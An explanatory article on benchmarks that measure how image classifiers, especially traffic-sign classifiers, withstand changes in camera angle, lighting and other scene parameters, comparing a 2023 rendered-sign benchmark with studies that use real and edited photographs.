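# Benchmarks for robustness to 3D scene changes: rendered traffic signs, photographs and driving perception

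## How an image depends on its scene, and what robustness to scene changes means

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which developers build by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the program labels example images correctly, rather than by writing rules by hand. Classifiers have labelled ordinary photographs of traffic signs, one of their older practical uses, with high accuracy since 2011. But a classifier that labels a sign correctly in one photograph can mislabel the same sign when the camera is further to the side or the sun is lower. Robustness means how reliably a classifier still gives the right label under such changes. A robustness benchmark is a fixed set of images or scenes, with a scoring rule, that researchers use to compare classifiers.

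### One stop sign, two camera angles

A small colour photograph shows a stop sign from directly in front. The sign is 60 pixels wide. Each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The red face of the sign has values near (190, 20, 30), and the white letters have values near (240, 240, 240).

If the camera now moves 20 degrees around the sign, at the same height and distance, the flat plate looks narrower, at about 56 pixels wide (60 times the cosine of 20 degrees). Its left and right edges each move inwards by almost two pixels. Pixels there that were red now show the background, which is a different part of the street from the new position. The letters also move closer together, so some pixels along their strokes change from white to red or from red to white, a difference of 220 in the green value alone. If the sun also strikes the plate from a new side, the rest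 of the red face changes too.

Changes in the camera or the sunlight do not change a stop sign's label, which depends only on which plate is on the post.

An image classifier can fail to recognise an object when the viewpoint changes slightly. Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, rendered a teapot from all sides and gave the images to InceptionV3, a network trained on photographs of everyday objects. A small change in viewing angle reduced the network's confidence in the label "teapot" from 100% to almost 0%, although people in Hamdi and Ghanem's laboratory recognised the teapot from every angle.

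### The rendering formula

To study such failures one has to separate what may change from what must stay the same. Venkatesh, Wong and Kolter (2023), in *Adversarial robustness in discontinuous spaces via alternating sampling & descent*, write each image in their traffic-sign benchmark as

$$x = \mathrm{Render}(p, t)$$

Here *t* is the sign, represented as a mesh (a 3D model built from small flat polygons) with the sign's picture on its surface. The scene parameters, *p*, are the numbers that describe everything else about the scene. In the larger version of the benchmark, Venkatesh and colleagues use 17 of them, including the camera's azimuth (its angle to the left or right of the sign, from −60 to 60 degrees), elevation, tilt and distance; the direction and colour of the light; and the shininess of the surface.

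Render is the renderer, a program that computes the image. For each pixel, it finds the mesh polygon behind it, takes the colour of the sign's picture at that point, and adjusts the colour for the light and the shininess. Pixels with no polygon behind them show background. The classifier *f* gives the answer *f*(Render(*p*, *t*)), which should still be *t* when *p* changes and *t* does not.

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (Jain, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) uses the same construction with more parameters, including weather, time of day and background. The function that produces the image can represent a real camera as well as a program, so in this framework a photograph also has scene parameters. However, usually nobody has recorded them, and nobody can change one while holding the others exactly fixed.

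Researchers can vary more in a scene than the camera and light. *RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) surveys 28 works on attacks that use a differentiable renderer, and sorts the contents of a scene into geometry, texture, position, illumination and sensors. A differentiable renderer computes the image and also how each pixel changes when a scene parameter changes slightly. The attacks altered textures in fifteen of the works, shapes in seven, the pose or position of objects in five, and the light in only two.

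### Average-case and worst-case accuracy

Suppose that a distribution *P* says how often each setting of the scene parameters occurs. Average-case accuracy is the probability of a correct answer when one picks a sign and draws a setting at random:

$$A_{\text{avg}} = \Pr_{t,\; p \sim P}\big[\, f(\mathrm{Render}(p,t)) = t \,\big]$$

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines a score of this form for photographs with added noise, blur, fog and other defects. The distribution in this definition approximates how often each defect occurs in the real world. The distribution of camera angles and light must also approximate real conditions, because an average over settings that drivers rarely meet doesn't measure robustness in the settings they usually meet.

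Worst-case accuracy needs no frequencies. It starts from *n* test scenes, each of them one sign *t*ᵢ with one starting setting *p*ᵢ, and from a perturbation set *S*, which contains the changes δ that the test allows around the starting setting:

$$A_{\text{worst}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \min_{\delta \in S}\; \mathbf{1}\big[\, f(\mathrm{Render}(p_i+\delta,\, t_i)) = t_i \,\big]$$

The term 1[…] is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a test scene counts only if the classifier is right under every allowed change. Venkatesh and colleagues call their version of this score robust test accuracy, and Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, call theirs a robustness score. In the latter paper's example, a score of 86.5% for rotations up to 15 degrees means that for 13.5% of the images they found some rotation in that range that led to a wrong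 label. They include only images that the classifier labels correctly before any change, so for the same classifier their score can differ slightly from one computed over all test scenes.

A small invented example shows how much the two scores can differ. It uses four test scenes, each with one sign, and two scene parameters, the sideways angle of the camera and the sideways angle of the light. Each angle can be −20, −10, 0, 10 or 20 degrees, which gives 25 images per sign and 100 in all. Every scene starts with both angles at 0, where the classifier classifies all four signs correctly.

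| Test scene | Wrong answers out of 25 | Settings that fail (camera, light) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | (20, −20) |
| Yield | 0 | none |
| Speed limit 50 | 4 | (20, −20), (20, −10), (20, 0), (10, −20) |
| No entry | 1 | (−10, 20) |

If all settings are equally likely, the average-case accuracy is 94%, since 6 of the 100 images fail. The worst-case accuracy is 25%, since only the yield sign is classified correctly under all its changes. If 90% of real views instead fall within 10 degrees on both angles, where this classifier makes no mistakes, average-case accuracy rises to about 99% and worst-case accuracy stays at 25%. If the perturbation set itself is limited to 10 degrees, worst-case accuracy rises to 100%. The classifier is the same in every case, so either score means very little without the distribution or perturbation set used to compute it.

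The position of the minimum in the formula also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich give a common definition of worst-case accuracy that puts the minimum outside the average. Taken literally, this measures accuracy under the single change that does the most damage when applied to all images. In the example, that change is (20, −20), which causes two signs to be misclassified and leaves an accuracy of 50%. The formula above uses the most damaging change for each test scene separately and gives 25%.

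Both scores count correct answers. Hendrycks and Dietterich count unchanged answers in a second measure, and Jain and colleagues do so in their definition of robustness. This is useful when nobody knows the true label, but a classifier that answers "yield" to every image would get a perfect score.

The gap in the toy example is realistic. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated ordinary photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their width. Random changes lowered accuracy by up to 30%. They also tested each image under a grid of 775 combinations and counted it as misclassified if any of them caused an error. By this measure, accuracy fell from 93% to 3% on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, and from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, which has a thousand categories. The networks are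 old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones, but the gap between random and worst-case accuracy comes from how the two scores are defined, and any comparison has to account for it.

When a test varies only two or three scene parameters, it can cover a whole grid of values. Hamdi and Ghanem mapped scores this way over camera azimuth and elevation and found what they call traps, which are views where a network's score collapses in the middle of a region where it is otherwise very confident. A coarse grid can miss a trap, and a fine grid soon requires too many images, because the number of images grows exponentially with the number of parameters. Five values for each of 17 parameters already make about 763 billion images per sign. With more than a few parameters, researchers can therefore search only a small part of the set. The search can miss failures, so the worst-case accuracy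 they report is an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy.

### Changing pixels and changing scenes

Much of the research on worst-case robustness concerns a different sort of change. In a pixel-level perturbation one takes the finished image *x* and adds a small amount to each pixel independently, up to a fixed limit. A typical budget might be 8 steps out of 255. Berghoff and colleagues also test a variant that may change a few pixels by any amount and must leave the rest alone. A scene-level perturbation changes *p* before the renderer runs:

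$$\text{pixel-level: } f(\mathrm{Render}(p,t) + \delta) \qquad\qquad \text{scene-level: } f(\mathrm{Render}(p+\delta,\,t))$$

A small change to the scene often changes pixel values a lot. If the camera tilts by one degree, the picture of the 60-pixel-wide stop sign turns around its centre, and a horizontal edge of a letter 20 pixels from the centre moves up or down by about a third of a pixel. A pixel that is part red and part white because it lies across this edge changes by about a third of the difference between the two colours, or nearly 80 steps in green. That is about ten times the budget of 8, from a tilt that a person would hardly notice. The budget applies to every pixel, so one such pixel is enough to put the new image outside it, and the letters of a stop sign have many. Turning the plate away from the camera also changes pixels at the rim from sign to background, as described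 earlier. Venkatesh and colleagues give this as one reason why the classifier's error can jump when a scene parameter changes smoothly.

A small change in light, however, can keep the whole image inside the budget. If the sun dims by 2%, a pixel at 200 drops only to 196. But almost none of the changes the budget allows could come from a change in the scene. When each pixel goes up or down independently, the result looks like faint noise, and no position of camera and lamp produces that pattern on a painted metal plate.

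A test at one level is therefore a poor substitute for a test at the other. Engstrom and colleagues found that training a network to withstand pixel-level changes did not make it robust to rotations and shifts. Berghoff and colleagues found the opposite in a traffic sign classifier with 99.0% accuracy. For at least 93.9% of the images, no rotation in the tested range caused an error, and the same was true for changes in brightness and for changes in hue. But the classifier was robust to pixel-level changes of a limited size on almost none of the images. However, Berghoff and colleagues rotated finished photographs in their own plane, which reproduces only one effect of a moving camera. Such a rotation does not narrow the sign or change how light falls on it.

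It is harder to limit the size of a change to a scene than to an image's pixels. Pixel values all have the same unit, so one limit can apply to all of them. Scene parameters mix degrees, metres and colours, and Jain and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether any single measure of distance suits them all. Using one means deciding how many degrees of camera angle count as much as a given shift in the colour of the light.

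### Cropped signs and whole streets

A sign recognition system in a car must find the signs in the camera image (detection), identify each one (classification), and follow it from frame to frame as the car approaches (tracking). Most robustness tests on signs cover only classification. The classifier receives an image already cropped to a single sign, so the only possible mistake is a wrong label.

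The standard collection of such crops is the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB). Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012, *Man vs. Computer*) made it from about ten hours of video, recorded by day on German roads in March, October and November 2010. For each physical sign they kept 30 images, evenly spaced along the car's approach. They dropped signs with fewer images and classes with fewer than nine signs, which left 43 classes. Berghoff and colleagues report 39,209 training images and 12,630 test images. At 30 images per sign, the test images show only 421 physical signs. All images of one sign are on the same side of the split, so a classifier cannot score well by memorising individual signs.

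In the crops, distant signs are small, some only 15 pixels across, and nearby signs are often blurred because the car is moving. In the 2011 competition on this test set, a committee of neural networks classified 99.46% of the images correctly, against an average of 98.84% for 32 people. A single right-of-way sign accounted for more than 15% of the committee's errors. The committee misclassified half of this sign's images, in which too much light had bleached most of the yellow centre, and classified the other half correctly.

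That lighting failure turned up by chance, but it is the kind that rendered tests are designed to find. GTSRB cannot be used to measure how much light causes it, because the image annotations do not record the light or the camera angle. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, the Bochum institute behind the benchmark, they cover each image's size, the position of the sign in it and, for the training images, the class.

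A traffic sign detector has to find signs in an image of the whole street. The Institut für Neuroinformatik collected 900 such images for *The German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark*, 600 for training and 300 for evaluation, each containing zero to six signs. The images measure 1360 by 800 pixels, according to Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues in *German Traffic Sign Detection Benchmark GTSDB*. The smallest signs are 16 pixels wide and fill about 1/4,000 of the image. A detector can miss a sign that small, or report a sign where there is only a shop front, and a test on cropped signs would not reveal either mistake. Cropping also hides part of the effect of distance. Berghoff and colleagues, for example, scaled every crop to one fixed size before classification, so a distant sign then differed from a near one mainly in sharpness.

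Researchers who want to measure robustness to scene changes hold three views on which test images to use. Some favour simple rendering, as in the 2023 traffic-sign benchmark, because it gives exact control over every scene parameter and requires few resources. Others trust only real photographs, since a car's camera produces those. A third group works on rendered, reconstructed or generated images that look realistic enough to stand in for photographs and still let the tester control the scene. These groups disagree about which scene parameters to vary and how far, whether to score the average or the worst case, whether a failure in a rendered image also occurs in a real one, and what can be inferred about driving from a score on single signs.

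## The case for simple rendered traffic signs

Venkatesh and colleagues mainly wanted a better method of searching for the settings of a 3D scene that make a classifier fail. They could then train the classifier on those failures, which is called adversarial training. To compare their method with older ones, they needed one set of scenes for training and testing all the classifiers. They found no standard set of this kind, so they built one from traffic signs.

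### What earlier 3D tests lacked

Venkatesh and colleagues think changing a 3D scene is more realistic than rotating a finished photograph or changing its pixels. Several groups had built tests with 3D scenes before 2023, but Venkatesh and colleagues argue that most were unsuitable for training and comparing robust classifiers.

Part of the problem was that most earlier 3D work aimed to show that an attack succeeds. *MeshAdv* (2019), for example, describes a method that shifts the corner points of a mesh, by amounts that people in a user study found negligible, until a network fails. Such an attack exposes a weakness in the networks it targets, but to compare ways of making networks robust, researchers also need common training data, an agreed set of perturbations and test scenes kept out of training.

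Venkatesh and colleagues also object that most earlier tests put no limits on the scene parameters. One of their examples is a study by Alcorn and colleagues, which the survey *Differentiable Rendering* (2020) describes as placing objects in unrestricted 6D poses, meaning any position and rotation in space. Hull and colleagues report that in this study InceptionV3 misclassified 97% of the pose space for objects it recognised in their usual pose. This figure counts a bus lying on its roof as heavily as a bus seen slightly from the left, so it gives little idea of how often the network would fail in traffic.

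The last objection is that the objects were unrealistic, and some attacks also distort them. In *Differentiable Visual Computing* (2019), a search adjusts 2,256 parameters of a scene with a stop sign, including the camera, the sun and the position of every vertex in the sign's mesh. After five steps the network labels the sign a handrail, and after 23 steps neither "street sign" nor "traffic light" is among its five most likely labels. By then the sign may no longer be shaped like a stop sign, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from the changes to the camera and sun.

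These objections do not apply to all earlier work. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (2018) also covers training on rendered failures and testing on real photographs, and its method represents light in a way that filters out unrealistic patterns. Jain and colleagues also used rendered failures to improve networks. These researchers went beyond attacks but did not produce a common benchmark.

Traffic signs avoid several of these problems. A real sign is a flat plate with a picture on it, so a simple mesh reproduces its shape almost exactly, whereas a simple mesh of a car or a dog leaves out a lot of detail. Road authorities specify each sign's shape, colours and symbol, so there is little doubt about the correct label. Sign recognition is also useful for driving, which gave Venkatesh and colleagues a basis for limiting the scene parameters. They chose camera angles they considered realistic for an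 autonomous vehicle.

### How the benchmark works

Venkatesh and colleagues built the dataset in five steps:

1. They took a pack of 56 traffic-sign meshes from TurboSquid, an online marketplace for 3D models. Each mesh is one class.
2. They placed a single sign in each scene, with one camera and one directional light, whose parallel rays imitate sunlight. They set up the scenes in Blender, a free 3D modelling program.
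3. For each sign, they drew settings of the scene parameters at random from fixed ranges and rendered 200 images with PyTorch3D, a software library that contains a differentiable renderer. This makes 11,200 images in all.
4. They held out one setting per sign for testing, which gives 56 test scenes. They used 90% of the remaining images for training (about 10,000) and 10% for validation, which means checking progress during training.
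5. They defined the perturbation set. Starting from a test scene, a search may raise or lower each parameter by up to 20% of its full range.

They did this for two versions of the benchmark. The smaller has seven parameters, for the position of the camera and the light. The larger has 17, adding the colour of the light and the shininess of the sign. The ranges in the table come from the supplement to Venkatesh and colleagues' paper, and the largest changes follow from the 20% rule.

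| Parameter | Range | Largest change | 7-parameter version | 17-parameter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera azimuth | −60° to 60° | ±24° | varies | varies |
| Camera elevation | −30° to 30° | ±12° | varies | varies |
| Camera tilt | −40° to 40° | ±16° | varies | varies |
| Camera distance | 0.2 to 0.3 m | ±0.02 m | varies | varies |
| Light azimuth | −25° to 25° | ±10° | varies | varies |
| Light elevation | −25° to 25° | ±10° | varies | varies |
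| Light distance | 0.5 to 0.8 | ±0.06 | varies | fixed at 0.5 |
| Hue of ambient, diffuse and specular light (3 parameters) | 60° to 180° | ±24° | not included | vary |
| Saturation of ambient, diffuse and specular light (3 parameters) | 0 to 1 | ±0.2 | not included | vary |
| Brightness of ambient light | 0.5 to 1 | ±0.1 | not included | varies |
| Brightness of specular light | 0 to 1 | ±0.2 | not included | varies |
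| Brightness of diffuse light | 1 | none | not included | fixed at 1 |
| Shininess of the sign | 0.2 to 1 | ±0.16 | not included | varies |

In the smaller version, the "light distance" row refers to the strength of the light, because parallel rays have no meaningful distance to their source. In the larger version, the brightness parameters control the strength, and light distance is constant. Diffuse brightness is also constant, so only 15 of the 17 parameters vary. The camera distances of 20 to 30 centimetres are presumably for a scaled-down model of a sign.

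Hue is a position on the colour circle, where 60° is yellow, 120° is green and 180° is cyan. Saturation runs from 0 for white light to 1 for pure colour. Venkatesh and colleagues chose the hues to imitate sunlight, but the range also includes strong greens that sunlight never has.

### Phong lighting

The words ambient, diffuse and specular come from a lighting model that Bui Tuong Phong published in 1975. It calculates the colour of each visible point on a surface as the sum of three parts:

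$$\text{colour} = T\,A \;+\; T\,D\,\max(0,\, n\cdot l) \;+\; S\,\max(0,\, r\cdot v)^{\alpha}$$

*T* is the colour of the sign's picture at that point. *A*, *D* and *S* are the colours and strengths of the ambient, diffuse and specular light.

The ambient part of the lighting is the same in every direction. It is a rough substitute for light that reaches the sign from the sky, the road and nearby buildings.

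The diffuse part depends on *n*·*l*, the cosine of the angle between the direction the surface faces, *n*, and the direction towards the light, *l*. It is largest when light hits the plate head-on and falls to zero when light only grazes the plate. The camera's position does not affect the diffuse part.

The specular part is the glare on a shiny surface. It depends on the angle between *r*, the direction in which a mirror would reflect the light, and *v*, the direction towards the camera. The exponent α is the shininess. A higher exponent makes the bright spot smaller and sharper. (The supplement lists shininess as a ratio rather than as an exponent.)

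The red face of the stop sign from the previous section has pixel values near (190, 20, 30). Suppose the light is white, with an ambient strength of 0.4, a diffuse strength of 0.6 and a specular strength of 0.3. If the light is 25 degrees to the right of the sign, the cosine of that angle is 0.91, so the ambient and diffuse terms together multiply the pixel values by 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.91, or about 0.94. This gives a slightly darker red, (179, 19, 28).

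A mirror would reflect this light 25 degrees to the left, so a camera 5 degrees to the left is 20 degrees from the centre of the glare. With a shininess exponent of 10, the specular part adds about 41 to each of the three colour values, and the red becomes a paler (220, 60, 69). With an exponent of 64, it adds only about 1. Shininess alone can therefore determine whether glare makes a sign's colour noticeably paler.

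The formula uses only the surface, the light and the camera, so it does not account for light bouncing between objects and produces no shadows by itself. It is fast because the renderer needs only one short calculation for each visible point. By contrast, the stop-sign attack in *Differentiable Visual Computing* used a more general renderer and 256 samples per pixel.

### What simplicity makes possible

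Rendered images need no manual labelling, and their labels contain no mistakes, because whoever renders an image has already chosen the mesh. The exact camera angle and light are also known. Recovering this information from photographs takes much more work. *REAP* (2022), a benchmark that tests how well sign recognition withstands printed patches, uses real street images. Each sign needed a class, an outline and an estimate of how its position and lighting would change a patch. An algorithm proposed these annotations for 14,651 signs in 8,433 images, and the team then checked every one and corrected the mistakes by hand.

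Rendering also lets a tester change one thing at a time. Older sign datasets do not allow this, according to the project page for *Traffic Sign Detection under Challenging Conditions*, a large collection of real and simulated road videos. In the 2023 benchmark, a tester can hold the camera still and move the light from −25 to 25 degrees in one-degree steps, so if the label changes at 18 degrees, the light is the cause. Venkatesh and colleagues show this control with grids of images in which only two parameters change, such as camera azimuth and tilt, or the colour and direction of the light. With a rendered copy of the bleached right-of-way sign from GTSRB, a tester could find the brightness at which a classifier begins to fail.

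A rendered scene is also easy to repeat. Anyone with the mesh, the renderer and a short list of parameter values can recreate an image, so two laboratories can test classifiers under identical conditions years apart. Repeating a photograph of a real sign would require waiting for the same sunlight, and the sign would probably be dirtier by then.

The renderer can also generate new images throughout training, so the supply isn't limited to the initial 200 per sign. Venkatesh and colleagues used this to examine the common suggestion that a classifier will become robust if it is trained on enough data. They trained one classifier on a continuous supply of new random images, then searched for its failures and found that they were common (a later section gives the scores). Nobody could run this experiment with photographs, because every collection of photographs is finite. However, the rendered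 images vary only in camera position, lighting and shininess. Each class has a single mesh, so the images never show a different stop sign, such as one with a dent or a faded border.

A differentiable renderer makes the search for failures more efficient. Let *L* be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The effect of a scene parameter on the loss is then a product of two terms:

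$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\cdot\frac{\partial x}{\partial p}$$

The network provides the effect of each pixel on the loss, and the renderer provides the effect of each scene parameter on each pixel. Together they form the gradient, which shows for all parameters at once which small changes would make the classifier worse. Without the gradient, a search would have to change each parameter separately and render another image each time, which means 15 extra images per step in the larger version. Jain and colleagues describe methods that sample the scene parameters without gradients as slow and computationally demanding. A search that only follows the gradient can get stuck where the loss jumps, so Venkatesh and colleagues combine gradients with random sampling.

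The whole set-up is also cheap, and the software is free. TurboSquid sells some of its models, although Venkatesh and colleagues call it an open source website. Its *Road Signs Pack* (2026), a different pack from theirs, costs $85. Their classifier is also small, with the first six layers of VGG16, an image network from 2014, and three more layers.

Fast rendering matters most in adversarial training, which has to keep searching for new failures as the classifier changes. In each of eight rounds, the search by Venkatesh and colleagues draws seven candidate changes to a scene, improves each with three gradient steps and uses the best ones to decide where to look next. This takes about 225 evaluations of the classifier per scene, or about 2.3 million to search each of the roughly 10,000 training scenes once. Their most thorough search for the smaller version takes about 15,300 evaluations per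 scene, or more than 150 million for the same training set. They considered this too much computation for training and used the search only for testing. Even the shorter search would have been impractical with a renderer that took a minute per image.

### What the scenes leave out

Each scene contains a single unobstructed sign with no dirt, scratches or stickers, and no rain, snow or fog. The classifier doesn't have to separate the sign from a street behind it. The images also lack real camera defects such as motion blur, noise and compression errors.

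The Phong model also does not reproduce how road signs look in headlights at night. Most signs have a retroreflective surface, which sends light back towards its source, so a driver sees the sign lit by the car's headlights. In the Phong model, specular reflection is strongest in the mirror direction, so light from one side of the sign reflects most strongly towards the other side.

Other sign datasets cover some of these conditions. CURE-TSR, a set of cropped signs hosted on IEEE DataPort, includes rain, snow, haze, shadow, dirt, blur and sensor errors. It combines real signs from Belgian road videos with simulated ones from a game engine, with the conditions added in visual effects software. These effects add variety but allow less control than changes to a 3D scene, because they are edits to finished footage. More realistic rendered sets, such as Synset Signset Germany, are meant to keep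 that control.

Simplified conditions are common in this field. Hull and colleagues find that attacks that use differentiable renderers make only basic changes to light and camera. They list shadows, coloured light, lens distortion, focus and exposure among the effects researchers have neglected. The 2023 benchmark varies the colour of the light but includes none of the others.

Venkatesh and colleagues describe their scenes as simplified but do not defend each omission. Judging by their stated aims, they would probably reply that a benchmark for comparing methods must contain the difficulty the methods are meant to overcome, but need not replicate the road. For them, that difficulty is a loss that jumps as the camera moves, which happens even with a single sign in an empty scene. All methods are tested on the same signs with the same limits, so the comparison is fair even if every score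 would be different in the rain. Adding a street, weather and dirt would make each image slower to render and each failure harder to explain.

This reply works well for search methods, the paper's main subject. It works less well for training methods, because their ranking could change with the conditions. For example, training against unusual camera angles may not help a classifier recognize a sign covered in snow. Venkatesh and colleagues also infer from their experiment with unlimited random images that a classifier would remain seriously vulnerable even if it were trained on endless real data. Such data would contain dirt, weather and many different copies of each sign, and the experiment had none of these. The inference may still be right, but the rendered scenes give it only limited support.

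### Availability and later use

Venkatesh and colleagues meant the dataset to serve as a benchmark for future methods as well as their own, but they do not appear to have released it publicly. The paper's conference page offers the text, the supplement and a citation entry, but no data or code. Wong's publication list at the University of Pennsylvania links to source code for many of his papers, but does not include this paper.

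There is also no clear sign that other researchers have used the benchmark. Hull and colleagues do not cite it in their 2024 survey, which covers closely related work. This is weak evidence because the survey includes only 28 works, but it is consistent with the lack of a public release.

Another group could build a similar benchmark, since the paper and its supplement specify the software, the parameter ranges and the size of the allowed changes. However, they identify the pack of meshes only by the name of the website, and they do not list the 56 settings held out for testing. The group could compare methods it ran itself, but it could not safely compare its scores with the published ones, because a difference might come from the meshes or the test scenes instead of the method.

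## The case for real photographs

A renderer can vary only what somebody has written into it. The 2023 traffic-sign benchmark has 17 scene parameters, and a classifier that handles all of them may still fail because of a sticker, a wet lens or an advertisement that looks like a sign. People who insist on real photographs expect many failures on the road to have causes like these that nobody thought to model. The bleached right-of-way sign in GTSRB is an example, since nobody had set out to test overexposed signs.

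A supporter of rendering can reply that a classifier that withstands many simulated changes will probably withstand unplanned ones too. If so, classifiers that do unusually well under synthetic changes should also do unusually well on photographs from a new source. The largest test of this prediction so far used ordinary photographs rather than traffic signs.

### Robustness beyond ordinary accuracy

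In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The classifiers included 78 standard networks, 86 that developers had tried to make more robust, and 30 trained on far more images than usual.

Some of the test conditions are synthetic, which here means edits to existing photographs: noise, blur, simulated fog, painting-like styles and pixel-level attacks. The other seven are natural distribution shifts, which use unedited photographs and arise from how people collected them. ImageNetV2 repeats the original ImageNet collection procedure with new photographs, ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, ImageNet-A contains photographs that one particular network had misclassified, and the other four sets consist of video frames.

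Raw accuracy on new photographs is a poor measure of robustness, because a network that is better in general will usually do better on them too. Taori and colleagues give the example of one network that falls from 80% on the standard photographs to 75% on new ones, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second is slightly more accurate on the new photographs, even though it lost 14 points and the first lost only 5.

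To remove the effect of ordinary accuracy, they plotted each standard network's accuracy on the new photographs against its accuracy on the standard ones, and fitted a line. The line gives β(*a*), the accuracy on new photographs to expect from a standard network with ordinary accuracy *a*. Effective robustness is a network's distance above that line:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{standard}}(f)\big)$$

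If the line predicted 68% for the first network in the example and 80% for the second, their effective robustness would be +7 and −4 points. A training method can raise ρ uselessly, by lowering ordinary accuracy a lot and accuracy on new photographs slightly less. Taori and colleagues therefore also compute relative robustness, which is accuracy on the new photographs with the method minus accuracy without it.

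On ImageNetV2, the line fits the standard networks almost perfectly, and most of the networks that developers had tried to make robust also lie close to it. Many of those networks had effective robustness to edited images, but this was a poor predictor of effective robustness to the new photographs. The correlation between average effective robustness across many kinds of edits and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was only 0.24. For pixel-level attacks, the correlation was −0.05.

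There were exceptions. Training on far more photographs helped on several natural shifts, though not for every network, and at best it reduced the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 only from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Adversarial training against pixel-level changes gave an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of neighbouring video frames, but the networks were so much less accurate overall that their relative robustness was −8.5 points. Synthetic changes helped most clearly on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where training on heavily transformed images gave 11.2 points of effective robustness.

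These results are strong evidence against assuming that robustness to one kind of change carries over to others. They are weaker evidence against testing with rendered traffic signs, because every synthetic change in the study edits a finished image rather than moving a camera or lamp in the scene. Taori and colleagues also say that robustness to a particular synthetic change might predict robustness to a particular natural one, even though average robustness over many synthetic changes does not.

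### Edited weather and real weather

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to reverse this finding. It compares networks that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, person and so on, all trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs. The researchers tested the networks on Cityscapes images with 15 kinds of edit, and on ACDC, a set of photographs from similar streets at night and in real fog, rain and snow. The correlation between the average score on the edited images and the score on ACDC was 0.759, and the researchers conclude that edited images are a reliable substitute for photographs of real conditions.

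However, they correlate raw scores. A network that is better at street scenes in general will tend to score higher on both sets, an effect that Taori and colleagues removed. Both results can therefore be true. Edited images may help a developer choose the better of two networks without showing whether a robustness method does more than raise ordinary accuracy.

The agreement also depends on the condition. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, 0.349 for fog, and 0.270 between edited brightness and real night. Edited frost predicted scores in real fog (0.680) much better than edited fog did, so an effect's name is a poor guide to the real condition it represents. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same pattern, but its analysis matches this one almost word for word, so it adds little independent confirmation.

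### Sorting photographs by what changed

Nobody knows exactly how the photographs in ImageNetV2 differ from the originals, so the cause of a drop in accuracy on them is unclear. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tried to fix this by sorting photographs by the single factor that had changed: the object's shape, pose (the direction it faces), texture or surroundings (which they call context), or the weather.

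They started from an existing collection of photographs with 3D pose labels and used ten of its categories, such as cars, chairs and boats. To find unusual examples, they searched the internet for combinations like "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". They then discarded by hand every photograph that looked ordinary or was unusual in more than one way. For shape and pose, they also split the existing collection so that the shapes and poses in the test images did not occur in training. Finally, three people removed training images that were too similar to the test images.

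*OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) increased the number of newly collected photographs from 2,632 to 7,983. It also added occlusion by pasting cut-out people, animals and plants over the images, rather than by using real photographs of hidden objects.

Both versions test data augmentation, which alters the training images to give a network more variety. One strong form, AugMix, blends each photograph with heavily altered copies of itself. The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, with and without AugMix.

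| What is unusual in the test photographs | OOD-CV, plain | OOD-CV, AugMix | OOD-CV-v2, plain | OOD-CV-v2, AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.2% | 87.6% | 83.9% | 84.5% |
| Shape | 73.2% | 73.0% | 68.7% | 68.9% |
| Pose | 73.8% | 73.3% | 76.1% | 76.2% |
| Texture | 76.2% | 82.1% | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| Context | 78.7% | 82.6% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| Weather | 69.2% | 75.2% | 71.5% | 74.5% |

In the first version, AugMix raised accuracy by 4 to 6 points for texture, context and weather, and slightly lowered it for shape and pose. The team attributes this to augmentation changing how an image looks but not the object's geometry. Results from the larger version only partly support this explanation. AugMix still barely changed accuracy for shape and pose, but the gain for texture disappeared and the gain for context shrank to 1.7 points. In object detection, other forms of augmentation helped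 a little with shape and pose, although the second paper repeats the original conclusion.

The finding about pose has so far held up for classifiers. It matters for traffic signs because changing an object's pose affects an image in much the same way as changing the camera angle. Although the finding comes from photographs, it also supports using 3D scenes. If altering finished images does not prepare a classifier for new angles, developers need another source of them, such as a renderer.

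The table also shows a reason for caution about photographs. In the first version, unusual weather hurt the plain network most and unusual context hurt it least. In the second, context did the most damage of these five factors, and weather did less than any except pose. The categories, factors and type of network were the same in both versions. The main difference was the set of photographs that people had found, and the label "weather" doesn't specify how much snow a picture contains.

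### Edited photographs of signs

CURE-TSR (Temel, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), the set of real Belgian and simulated signs from the previous section, contains 2,206,106 images of 14 types of sign. It includes 12 kinds of "challenge" at five fixed levels of severity. The challenges are rain, snow, haze, shadow, dirt, two sorts of blur, darkening, overexposure, noise, loss of colour and errors in video compression.

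Temel and colleagues added all of these effects by editing. The rain consists of simulated particles, and the dirt consists of extra images laid over the frame. For haze, they combined several filters and adjusted the position by hand in each frame to give an impression of depth. Much of the footage is real, but no camera recorded any of the bad conditions. The dataset is large mostly because of repetition. The 200,040 images in the main test are 3,334 cropped signs, each in 60 edited forms.

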